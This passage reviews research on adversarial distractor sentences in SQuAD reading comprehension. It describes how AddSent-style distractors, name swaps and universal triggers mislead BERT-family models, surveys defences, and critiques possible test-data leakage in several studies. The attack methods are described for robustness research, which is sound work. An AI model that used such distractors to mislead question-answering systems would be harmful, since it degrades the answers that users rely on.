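A result from Maharana and Bansal also fits this explanation. After training on their broad mixture, RoBERTa scored 79.44 with two distractors in the passage and 68.00 with one. Before that training, two distractors were much harder than one. If the explanation is right, training with four distractors taught the model two new shortcuts in place of the old one. Testing the model with several dissimilar distractors at the start of the passage would help check this, as would training it with the four distractors scattered through the passage.

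### The 2026 ELECTRA result

In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported an exact match of 89.89 on AddSent, less than a point below the same model's score on ordinary SQuAD. They trained two sizes of ELECTRA on mixtures of ordinary and AddSent passages and found that 20% AddSent worked best for both. These are their main exact-match scores:

| Model and training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
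| ELECTRA-small, SQuAD only | 78.16 | 53.99 |
| ELECTRA-small, 20% AddSent | 62.85 | 66.57 |
| ELECTRA-base, SQuAD only | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| ELECTRA-base, 20% AddSent | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| ELECTRA-base, 20% AddSent and entity training | 90.73 | 89.89 |

The entity training in the last row aims at swapped names. A program finds up to five other names, dates or places in the passage that have the same type as the correct answer. An extra term in the training objective then rewards the model for scoring the correct answer above them:

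L = −log [ exp(S) / (exp(S) + Σ exp(Sᵢ)) ]

S is the model's score for the correct span, and each Sᵢ is its score for one of the rivals. This term has the same weight as the ordinary training objective. It added only 1.5 points on AddSent. The mixed training data had already produced most of the gain, so the value of the overall result depends on where that data came from.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say they started from 1,779 AddSent training examples, but the released file has no training split. Hugging Face lists its 3,560 items as a single validation split, and Fajcik and colleagues also treat all of them as test data. The model was almost certainly trained on one half of this file and tested on the other. Half of 3,560 is 1,780, and fifteen of the paper's sixteen different AddSent scores are exactly what a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780 would give. For example, 1,600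 correct answers would give the reported 89.89. The exception, 68.90, fits the full 3,560.

This would matter less if the halves had no questions in common. The paper does not describe the split, but the halves probably do share questions. Most questions in the file have several versions, all with the same correct answer. Because the number of versions varies, a split by question would produce exactly equal halves only by luck. If the items were instead divided at random, more than four in five of the test items would have had another version of the same question in the training half, and the model could have answered them correctly from memory. Cutting the file in the middle would also give equal halves, but would separate few versions if the file keeps them together.

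The ordinary passages may also have come from the test data. The larger model's training mixture included 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the size of SQuAD's development set, which supplied the questions for the SQuAD scores. If these were the same questions, the model had been trained on the answers to both of its tests. That would help explain why its SQuAD score rose by 4.5 points, when retraining on distractors had slightly lowered it in the 2017 and 2018 studies. But the smaller model's SQuAD score fell by 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with training on the test questions, unless its ordinary examples came from somewhere else.

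Even with a perfectly clean split, a model trained on one half could use two shortcuts on the other, because every distractor in the file is the last sentence of its passage and the fake answers in both halves come from the same short list. Jia and Liang had found this problem in 2017. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh compare their result with BiDAF's rise from 34.8 to 70.4, but do not mention its 39.2 on AddSentMod. They never moved the distractor or changed its fake answer. AddOneSent, one of the tests they leave to future work, would not fill this gap, because it draws on the same sentences in the same position.

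## Whether the fault lies in the dataset or in the model

Wang and Bansal found with AddSentDiverse that a model trained on varied distractors can learn to reject them anywhere in a passage. The models of 2017 had not learned this from SQuAD alone. SQuAD may have given them no reason to, or something in the models may have prevented it. Which explanation is right affects what we can conclude about whether such models understand text when their F1 falls from 75.4 to 36.4.

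### From failure to lack of understanding

Jia and Liang wanted a test that would reward systems for understanding language. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The altered examples are valid, so the original answer is still correct.
2. A reader who understood the passage and the question would keep that answer.
3. The models often change theirs.
4. Therefore, the models' high scores on ordinary SQuAD do not show that they understand what they read.

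Invalid examples, in which the distractor answers the question, can explain little of the drop in model scores. Jia and Liang found only one among 100 model failures, and human scores fell just 3.4 points under AddOneSent.

The claim about what an understanding reader would do is harder to defend because understanding has no agreed definition. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, point out that teachers speak of levels of understanding and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a reader understood nothing. They propose three conditions for human-level competence at a task. The system must perform the task correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent speaker would also find relevant, and keep doing so when the inputs change in ways that do not trouble competent speakers. AddOneSent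 tests the last condition fairly directly. People coped with the added sentence, while the sixteen models lost 28.8 points on average, so the argument can work without a full definition of understanding.

An adversary that searches for failures will find some in almost any system. Bowman (2021) makes this point in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* about test sets that people build by looking for a model's errors. If a model ever makes mistakes, someone can assemble a set on which it scores zero, and that score doesn't measure its general ability. The objection applies to AddAny and, to a lesser degree, to AddSent, but not to AddOneSent, which never queries the model.

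Bowman also objects to later papers that cited the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general, although by 2019 a pretrained model had cut the error rate on the same tests by about half. The result holds for the models that Jia and Liang tested, but researchers have to test other models separately.

### What SQuAD rewards

The most serious objection is to the conclusion drawn about the models, even if all three premises are true. A model learns from its training examples what counts as a good answer, and training on SQuAD almost never penalises it for choosing the sentence most like the question. Jia and Liang later took a version of this view. In *Know What You Don't Know*, which they wrote with Pranav Rajpurkar, they say that one root cause of the problem is SQuAD's guarantee that every question has an answer in the passage.

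Other datasets have similar weaknesses. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) checked whether the passage sentence with the most matches to the question's words contained the answer. In most of the datasets, it did for a large share of the questions, and simple baseline systems generally did better on those questions. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested BERT-based models on five datasets in several ways and found that no dataset was robust to all the tests.

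TF-IDF ranks the answer sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions, so a model that only counted shared words would pick the wrong sentence for nearly a fifth. Training on those questions pushes a model towards a better measure of resemblance, such as one that recognises paraphrases. It probably does little to teach the model to reject a sentence that matches almost the whole question, offers an answer of the right type and differs only in a name, because Wikipedia paragraphs seldom contain such a sentence.

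An experiment by Welbl and colleagues shows how much the training data matters. They trained BERT on SQuAD questions whose passages had only one candidate of the right type, such as a single date for a question about a date. The model could answer these by picking the only date. The test passages had several candidates. In a second run, they added questions with swapped names to the training data and taught the model that the passage did not answer them. In a third, they pooled and reshuffled all the examples, so that some training passages had several candidates too. These are the F1 scores:

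| Type of answer | One candidate in training | With unanswerable questions added | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The benefit is inflated in the last column because reshuffling also moved easier passages into the test. In the first two columns, which use the same test, the added questions raised the score by 3.5 to 10.9 points without any change to the model's design.

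If the objection is right, it supports Jia and Liang's conclusion about the scores. The models still lacked the skill of telling a distractor from an answer, whatever the reason. But the objection would count against the stronger claim that networks of this kind cannot learn that skill. Jia and Liang did not claim this, though a reader could easily infer it from their result.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked more closely at what a model was matching. They studied QANet, a reading model that came out after the 2017 tests, and used a method called integrated gradients to measure how much each question word contributed to its answer. Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives its answer when it reads the question x, and let x′ be an empty question. The contribution of part i of the question is

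IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the empty question to the real one. The integral adds up how sensitive the probability is to part i along the way, and the contributions of all the parts sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Mudrakarta and colleagues found that QANet often gave little weight to words that should have mattered. Jia and Liang's distractors were 50% more likely to succeed if they contained the question nouns that had contributed most to the original answer. This fits the idea that the model looks for a few key words and accepts a sentence that has them. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest fixing this problem with either better training data or an inductive bias, meaning a preference built into the model's design. One can test whether better data is enough by changing only the data.

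### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a general method. They take a model that has finished its ordinary training and train it a little further on a small number of examples from a challenge set, such as passages with distractors. They stop when the score on the original development set has not improved for five rounds, then test the model on both the original and the challenge examples. They distinguish three outcomes:

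| Challenge score | Original score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original dataset lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| May or may not rise | Falls | The challenge set conflicts with the original dataset in some way |

They also applied the method to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and got clear examples of the first two outcomes. One challenge set adds the words "and true is true" to the second sentence. After training on only 100 of these examples, the ESIM model closed over 90% of the gap and kept its original score. That is too few examples to teach a model much about language, so ESIM's original training data probably just lacked such padding. Another challenge set contains spelling errors, and further training on it barely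 helped, even when the model's input included the individual letters of each word.

On Jia and Liang's distractors, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap after training on 400 examples, but its performance on the original SQuAD questions fell by about 7%. QANet behaved similarly. This is the third outcome, and it has more than one possible explanation because the distractor was always the last sentence.

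Liu and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to avoid the last sentence, where the distractor was placed, which would explain both the gain on passages with distractors and the loss on the original ones. About a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence. If the rest are spread evenly over the other four sentences of an average passage, about 17% of all answers are in the last one. A model that began missing two in five of those would lose about 7 points. But Liu and colleagues did not move the distractor, so their scores cannot rule out that BiDAF had learned to compare names properly and lost some other skill.

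The procedure may also have caused some of the loss. The further training used only challenge examples, with no ordinary passages to preserve the model's earlier performance. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on a mixture of the two, it lost only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the best challenge score. This rate controls how much each example changes the model, so a lower one might have given a smaller gain but also a smaller loss.

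A challenge set on numerical reasoning had the same outcome, and there is an explanation for it. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic from. Three simple rules classify 82% of the examples correctly. One is to answer "neutral" whenever the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than". The model could therefore do well by learning a quirk of the challenge set. If BiDAF likewise learned the position of the distractor, its recovery is little evidence about either SQuAD or BiDAF.

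### The 2024 follow-up

Chen and Tanrikulu repeated the experiment with a small ELECTRA model and added a test that Liu and colleagues had left out. They shuffled the sentences of every AddOneSent passage, so that the distractor was no longer always last. They also compared three ways of choosing the training examples: at random, at random from those with a distractor, and by "dataset cartography". For the last of these, they trained a model on the challenge set for five rounds, recorded its F1 on each example after every round, and kept the 500 examples whose scores varied most. The table gives F1, including scores on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions:

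| Further training | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 examples with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most variable examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The 500 most variable examples raised the score by 12.4 points on AddOneSent and by 7.0 on the shuffled version. The 700 random examples raised it by 10.3 and 4.9. Chen and Tanrikulu take the shuffled scores as a sign that their method did more than teach the model to avoid the last sentence. That seems right, but only about half of the gain remained on the shuffled version. The score fell by 2 to 3 points on SQuAD, less than BiDAF's did, and also fell on TriviaQA.

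A bigger problem is that Chen and Tanrikulu describe no separate test set. They seem to have trained the model on 500 of the 1,787 AddOneSent examples and then tested it on all 1,787. Exact match rose by 13.3 points, or about 237 answers, so memorised answers from the 500 could account for the whole gain. Memorising would also help on the shuffled passages, since their questions and answers are the same. It could also explain why choosing the most variable examples worked best. The model sometimes gets these questions wrong but can learn to get them right, so training on them raises the total most. The follow-up therefore doesn't establish what the model had learned.

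### Repairing the dataset

*Know What You Don't Know* tried to remove the weakness from SQuAD itself with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the existing ones. Crowdworkers wrote up to five of these for each paragraph. Each question had to be about things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it. The unanswerable question asks for the name of the treaty, and a model that looks for the nearest name of the right sort will choose the Act.

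SQuAD 2.0 nearly reverses AddSent's method by adding a question that no sentence in the paragraph answers, instead of a sentence that does not answer the question. In a sample of 100 of these new questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date and 20 used an antonym, the two changes that AddSent makes. Some others inserted or removed a negation, and some asked about a condition that nothing in the paragraph satisfied. Seven turned out to be answerable.

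The best of three models, DocQA with ELMo word vectors, scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD test set but only 66.3 on the new one. On the new set, people scored 89.5, and a program that never answered would have scored 48.9.

To find out whether human writers were necessary, the same study also made unanswerable questions automatically. One method paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article. The other applied the word swaps from AddSent to the question. The models trained and tested on each kind in turn, with about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in each test. These are the F1 scores:

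| Model | Different paragraph | AddSent's word swaps | Human-written (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with a no-answer option | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The word-swapped questions were the easiest of the three for every model, and the best score on them was 22 points above the best on SQuAD 2.0. Even a version of BiDAF could learn to detect the swaps, which is good evidence that the models of 2017 failed partly because they lacked suitable training examples. However, it may have done so without comparing the question to the passage. A program's substitutions can leave odd phrases such as "Champ Bowl", and a model could learn to reject questions that contain them.

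The human-written questions remained hard even for models that had trained on tens of thousands of them. In Liu and colleagues' terms, that looks more like a weakness of the models, at least those of 2018. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, treat AddSent and SQuAD 2.0 as two tests of the same fault, which they call over-confidence. They attribute it partly to overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely, and partly to the similar vectors of words such as "America" and "Canada". Wang and Bansal had noted the same problem with "domestic" and "foreign". More varied data would address the overfitting, but the similar vectors are part of how the model represents words.

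### Whether SQuAD 2.0 helps against distractors

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three pretrained models on the original SQuAD or on SQuAD 2.0, then tested them on answerable questions with a distractor added. They made their own distractors by a method similar to AddOneSent, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017. In the last column below, they did not let the model reply that a question had no answer, and took its best span instead:

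| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 changed the kind of mistake the models made, though it first appeared to make them worse. After RoBERTa trained on the original SQuAD, adding the distractor changed its answer from correct to wrong on 24.5% of the questions. After it trained on SQuAD 2.0, this happened on only 8.0%, but on another 20.5% it went from the correct answer to replying that there was none. It had often rejected the distractor without returning to the real evidence.

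Models trained on the original SQuAD always have to give an answer, so it is fair to compare them with SQuAD 2.0 models that are forced to give one too. When forced to answer, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did 5 to 7 points better with distractors and about equally well without them. On SQuAD, this gain removes only between a fifth and a third of the drop that the distractors cause. On five other question-answering datasets, the average score with distractors rose from 39.3 to 42.3.

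Tran and colleagues suspected that the models still looked for the sentence most like the question and then judged from that sentence alone whether the question had an answer. To test this, they added sentences to the passages that copied most of the question but put "not" before an adjective. One question asks what choice is typically left independent, and the correct answer is "encoding". The added sentence ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent". Such sentences lowered the F1 of the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 by 57 to 61 points. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the models switched from answering correctly to giving no answer.

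Models seem to have learned from SQuAD 2.0 to check the most similar sentence before accepting it, but not to look at other sentences when that check fails. Tran and colleagues report no scores on this test for models trained on the original SQuAD, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the questions SQuAD 2.0 added.

Training on SQuAD 2.0 also made models less vulnerable to an attack by Welbl and colleagues that swaps names in questions. A short search succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on the original SQuAD and on 34% for one trained on SQuAD 2.0. Welbl and colleagues then added many more name-swapped questions to the SQuAD 2.0 training data, all labelled as having no answer. This raised the F1 of BERT-large from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. They put no distractors into the training passages, so the model could not have learned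 where distractors usually appear or which fake answers they contain.

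## Models built to resist distractors

Other researchers have tried to make models resist distractors without training them on any, by changing how a model reads the passage or the way it is trained. None of the studies below reports a test with the distractor in a different position. That matters less than it did for retraining, because a model that has seen no distractors can't have learned where they usually appear.

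The scoring rule matters more, because some of these studies probably count each question once, while others seem to average over every item in the released files. The safest comparison is between a model with the defence and the same model without it.

### Selecting a sentence first

Min and colleagues had found that most SQuAD questions need only one sentence of the passage. They therefore put a small network, the selector, in front of the model that finds the answer (the reader). If the selector drops the distractor, the reader never sees it. The selector works as follows:

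1. For each word in a sentence, it computes a weighted average of the question's word vectors and attaches it to the word, much as BiDAF does.
2. It runs an LSTM over the sentence and another over the question, in both directions.
3. It compresses the question into one vector, compares this with every word of the sentence, and keeps the strongest matches.
4. It turns the result into two scores, one for the sentence answering the question and one for it not doing so.
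5. After scoring every sentence separately, it passes on those above a threshold, or just the best one.

Two training techniques together helped the selector rank the answer sentence first for 91.2% of ordinary questions, up from 85.8%. One was to start the selector from the weights of a reader trained only on answer sentences. The other was to label an answer sentence as a wrong choice in the selector's training data if the reader could get no part of the answer from it.

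Min and colleagues tested the selector with two readers, the elaborate DCN+ and the simpler, faster S-Reader. For the distractor tests, the selector passed on only its top sentence. These are the F1 scores:

| Reader | Input | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+ | Whole passage | 83.1 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| DCN+ | Selected sentence | 79.2 | 59.7 | 67.5 |
| DCN+ | Answer sentence | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
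| S-Reader | Whole passage | 79.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | Selected sentence | 78.7 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | Answer sentence | 84.3 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The selector raised DCN+ by 7.1 points on AddSent but S-Reader by only 0.8, which left the two readers about a point apart. A likely reason for the difference in gains is that the selector has the same encoder as S-Reader and starts from S-Reader's weights, so the same sentences probably mislead both. DCN+ was the weaker reader on altered passages and gained from having its sentences selected by a network more like S-Reader.

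Min and colleagues compared their 59.7 and 67.5 with Mnemonic Reader's 46.6 and 56.0, the best scores of 2017, and reported a large advance. However, the two sets of scores seem to have been calculated differently. A reader that gets only the answer sentence has the same input in every version of a question, so its AddSent and AddOneSent scores would be identical if each question counted once. These scores differ slightly for both readers, as they would if averaged over all items, because the two files contain different numbers of versions of each question.

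A second check agrees. Suppose that the scores are averages over all items and that each reader did as well on the files' unaltered items as on SQuAD. The scores on the altered items alone would then be:

| Reader and input | Altered items, AddSent | Altered items, AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|
| DCN+, whole passage | 41 | 39 |
| DCN+, selected sentence | 52 | 53 |
| S-Reader, whole passage | 49 | 49 |
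| S-Reader, selected sentence | 51 | 51 |

The two columns nearly match, as expected, because AddOneSent draws its sentences from AddSent's pool. If each question counted once, DCN+ with the selector would score about 58 on AddOneSent, only 2 points above Mnemonic Reader instead of 11.5. The selector would improve DCN+ by about 10 points instead of the reported 4.

The selector's remaining weakness is its choice of sentence. DCN+ scored above 84 when given the answer sentence, but only about 52 on altered passages when given the sentence the selector picked. Without a distractor, the selected sentence gave a score of 79.2, so the selector must have picked the distractor in about a third of the altered passages. It was trained only on ordinary SQuAD passages, which did little to teach it a stricter test than resemblance to the question.

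Scoring sentences separately prevents the selector from favouring or avoiding a sentence because of its position, but it also loses the context. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the question is which theory states that slow geological processes are still at work. The passage names uniformitarianism in one sentence and begins the next with "This theory states". The selector chose the second sentence and missed the name. AddSent distractors seldom have this problem, because they repeat the question's wording in a single complete sentence.

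### Word knowledge from WordNet

Wang and Jiang (2018) introduced the Knowledge Aided Reader in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*. (They are not the Wang and Jiang who built Match-LSTM.) They argued that people resist misleading sentences partly because they know how words relate, for example that "facilitate" means "help" and that Brooklyn is a borough. Their model gets such knowledge from WordNet, the database that AddSent also uses to find antonyms.

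WordNet groups words by meaning and links related groups, for instance when one thing is a kind or part of another. A chain of three links connects "keratin" to "parrot", because keratin is a substance in feathers, a feather is part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird. Before the model reads the text, a program takes each word in the question and passage and lists the passage words within three links of it, an average of about 2.2 words for each. Allowing longer chains lowered accuracy on ordinary SQuAD, because more of the connections were irrelevant.

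The model uses these lists in two places. Before comparing question words with passage words using BiDAF's similarity formula, it adds to each word's vector a summary of the passage words linked to it. When it later compares the passage with itself, each word can attend only to its linked words instead of the whole passage.

The full model scored 84.9 F1 on the development set, 60.1 on AddSent and 72.3 on AddOneSent. Wang and Jiang also replaced both parts with ordinary attention and reported how far the scores fell, which gives the baseline:

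| | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 80.7 | 52.3 | 63.2 |
| WordNet links | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 |

About half of the improvement on distractors therefore only reflects the model's improvement on ordinary passages. The other half, 4 to 5 points, suggests better resistance. The scores fail the check that Min and colleagues' scores passed (the implied figures for altered items are 50 and 56), so they probably count each question once and are comparable with the 2017 scores.

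It is less clear why the links help. The lists show that two words are related but not whether they are synonyms or antonyms, a distinction that the flags added to AddSentDiverse training did make. The links may therefore be more useful for recognising the real evidence when its wording differs from the question's than for rejecting the distractor. Wang and Jiang did not examine which questions improved.

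### Matching the question part by part

A distractor such as "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991" matches the question "What day was Super Bowl 50 played on?" in almost everything except the name of the game. A standard model produces one score for the whole answer, so strong matches on several parts of the question can outweigh a bad match on another. Chen and Durrett built a model that has to match each part separately.

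A program first splits the question and the passage into verbs and the phrases that go with them, such as who did something and when. It connects each verb to its phrases and links phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game". The model then assigns every part of the question to a part of the passage. BERT supplies a vector for each part, and the score of an assignment is the sum of the scores of its pairs:

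f = Σ S(qᵢ, cᵢ)

Here qᵢ is a part of the question, cᵢ is the passage part assigned to it, and S is the product of their vectors. Neighbouring parts of the question must be assigned to passage parts at most three links apart, which stops the model from collecting matches from all over the text. The phrase assigned to the question word, here "what day", indicates the sentence with the answer, and an ordinary BERT model extracts the exact span from that sentence.

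To choose the wrong date, the model would have to match "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl", and the low score of that pair would count against the answer. Chen and Durrett trained the model on ordinary SQuAD and compared it with standard BERT. They gave scores over the full files and for the altered passages alone:

| F1 | Standard BERT | Part-by-part matching |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.8 | 84.7 |
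| AddSent, full file | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| AddSent, altered only | 39.2 | 47.1 |
| AddOneSent, full file | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| AddOneSent, altered only | 52.6 | 60.1 |

The method gained between 7 and 8 points on altered passages and lost 3 points on unaltered ones. Its full-file scores for AddSent are hard to compare with anyone else's because they would make sense only if unaltered passages carried about half the weight. Those passages make up 28% of the items in the file, or 21% of the total if each question counts once.

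The matching model also did better than standard BERT against universal triggers, which are fixed strings of mostly ungrammatical text that other researchers had designed to mislead SQuAD models on any passage. On "why" questions, the triggers lowered standard BERT's score by 16.8 points and the matching model's by 3.8, so the method helps somewhat against text that AddSent did not produce.

Separate scores show where an answer is weak. Chen and Durrett let the model decline to answer when its worst pair scored far below its best, and its accuracy rose on the questions it did answer. Standard BERT could not improve its accuracy this way on altered passages. Its most confident answers were often wrong, perhaps because a distractor can match the question more closely than the real evidence does.

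In another experiment, the model could match a name only with an identical name. F1 rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the model answered only 60% of the questions. It still did worse than on ordinary SQuAD, because in some passages no chain of links led from the right name to the answer.

The model can still match the wrong phrases. In one example, a very confident match between verbs forced it to pair "Luther's 95 Theses" with "Jeff Dean". Training on ordinary SQuAD had evidently led it to give matching verbs too much weight.

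### Training on translated passages

In *QANet*, Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) replaced the LSTM with faster operations that process all the words of a passage at once. The extra speed let them train on more data, which they produced by translating SQuAD's passages into French or German and back into English. They translated each sentence five ways, then translated each result back five ways, which gave 25 paraphrases. To make a new passage, they replaced each sentence with one of its paraphrases, chosen at random, and left the question unchanged.

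Translation can also change the answer, as when "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became "Department of Preparatory Studies" in one passage. The program therefore searched the new sentence for the words that shared the most pairs of letters with the original answer, and dropped the paraphrase if no words matched closely enough.

The extra data raised F1 on the development set from 82.7 to 83.8. Yu and colleagues submitted the model to an evaluation server for the distractor tests, and it scored 45.2 on AddSent and 55.7 on AddOneSent. They suggested that the model was robust, probably because of the noisy training data, but reported no distractor scores for a model trained without that data.

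QANet's scores show little sign of robustness to distractors. It lost 38.6 points on AddSent and 28.1 on AddOneSent, about the same as the average losses of the sixteen models from 2017 (39.0 and 28.8). It still scored higher than most of them because it had started higher. Paraphrases teach a model that different wording can have the same meaning, but a distractor is worded like the question and means something else.

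### Small changes to the word vectors

A common defence in image recognition is to train the model on images with faint noise chosen to make it misclassify them. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, applied this method to BERT by adding the noise to the vectors that represent words, since words themselves cannot change by tiny amounts.

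Let x stand for the word vectors of the question and passage, and L for the training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient g shows how each entry of x affects L. The method moves x a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

r = ε × |x| × g / |g|

Here |x| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors, and ε sets the size of the change, which was 1% for SQuAD. The model then trains on both the original and the changed vectors, with the same correct answer:

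total loss = L(x) + L(x + r)

Their best version also used a variant that finds whichever change most alters the model's predictions and trains the model to keep them steady under that change. Because this variant needs no correct answers, they could use the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 as extra text.

Two later methods refined the choice of perturbation. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, noted that the usual method treats each occurrence of a word separately, like a pixel in an image. Their method, PQAT, uses one perturbation for all of a word's occurrences in passages and another for all its occurrences in questions. Two tables store these perturbations during training, and the finished model does not need them.

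Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, looked at which part of the model the perturbations affected. On some tasks, the perturbations mostly misled the final layer, which picks the answer, and hardly changed the vectors that the rest of the network produces for each word in context. Their method, CreAT, looks for a perturbation that raises the loss and also turns these vectors as far as possible from their original direction:

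δ* = the δ that maximises D(δ) − τ × cos(h(x), h(x + δ))

D measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer, h(x) stands for the vectors in context, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the direction has not changed. The constant τ balances the two aims. When τ is 0, the method is ordinary perturbation training.

These are the F1 scores from the three studies, including FreeLB, an earlier and faster form of perturbation training that Wu and colleagues used for comparison:

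| Model | Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2019) | Ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large (2019) | Perturbed, with unanswerable questions | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (2021) | Ordinary | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa-base (2021) | Perturbed | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa-base (2021) | PQAT | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |
| BERT-base (2023) | Ordinary | | 65.7 | 74.3 |
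| BERT-base (2023) | FreeLB | | 67.4 | 74.8 |
| BERT-base (2023) | CreAT | | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| DeBERTa-large (2023) | Ordinary | | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| DeBERTa-large (2023) | CreAT | | 87.3 | 90.2 |

The 2023 scores are not comparable with the others, probably because Wu and colleagues averaged over all items instead of taking the worst answer for each question. Other researchers who took the worst answer found about 53 F1 for BERT-base on AddSent, 12 points below the 65.7 in the table. The check used on Min and colleagues' scores also supports this explanation. If BERT-base scores 88.7 on SQuAD, the check gives implied scores of 57 and 56 on the altered items. For RoBERTa-base it gives 47 and 40, so the 2021 scores probably count each question once.

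Some of CreAT's 3.8-point gain on AddSent may also come from additional pretraining rather than from the method itself. Wu and colleagues applied CreAT during 100,000 extra steps of pretraining, in which the model learns to fill in missing words, and then trained the model on the task in the ordinary way. On *Adversarial GLUE*, they found that the same amount of plain pretraining raised BERT's average from 35.4 to 36.4, compared with 39.1 for CreAT. They did not report this comparison for AddSent.

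### Why the gains are modest

PQAT's gain of 5.0 points on AddSent is the largest in the table, but an older model gained more than 34 points from training on AddSentDiverse. PQAT still lost 27.6 points to the distractors, compared with 31.8 for RoBERTa. In 2019, Yang and colleagues concluded that the method does little against distractors and that its higher scores mostly reflect a better model overall. It removed about 12% of BERT's remaining error on ordinary passages, but only 6% on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent. PQAT's results are somewhat more favourable, since it removed 12% of the error on AddSent and 15% on AddOneSent, compared with 9% on ordinary passages.

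Perturbation training is meant to reduce oversensitivity by training the model to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. AddSent tests overstability, and learning to ignore even smaller differences does not help a model that already confuses "domestic" with "foreign". Perturbation training also never adds a sentence to the passage, so it does not teach the model to choose between two pieces of evidence.

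Perturbation training does seem to improve the handling of rare words, whose vectors get little training. Yang and colleagues sorted SQuAD 2.0 questions by the share of rare words in the text. The method added 2.2 points on the questions with the highest share and 0.9 on those with the lowest.

Zhou and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training BERT only on examples in which they had replaced words with synonyms. This raised its score on synonym swaps from 73.1 to 79.9, but on questions with distractors it scored 48.8 F1, the same as after ordinary training. The model had learned to accept synonyms without getting better at noticing changes that alter meaning.

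BERT did worse in the reverse case, scoring 26.4 on synonym swaps after training only on distractors and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions may have caused part of the drop by teaching it to reply too often that there was no answer.

Zhou and colleagues' own method adjusts the model's probabilities after it has read the passage. A program compares the names, dates and other words in the question with those in the sentence that contains a possible answer. WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, help it decide whether each pair means the same or something different. Each matching pair counts as +1 and each conflicting pair as −1, with learned weights for their importance. A small network also judges whether the verbs agree. If p is the model's original probability for an answer and f is the combined result of these comparisons, the new probability is

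q = p × exp(f) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Suppose that a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6 and "Prague" 0.4, and that f is −1 for the sentence about Tadakatsu and +1 for the sentence about Tesla. The two products are about 0.22 and 1.09, so "Prague" now has a probability of 0.83 and wins.

This adjustment raised the distractor score of the BERT model trained only on synonym swaps from 48.8 to 77.2. That is by far the largest gain here from a method not trained on distractors, but Zhou and colleagues used their own selection of test questions, so the result is not comparable with the 2017 scores.

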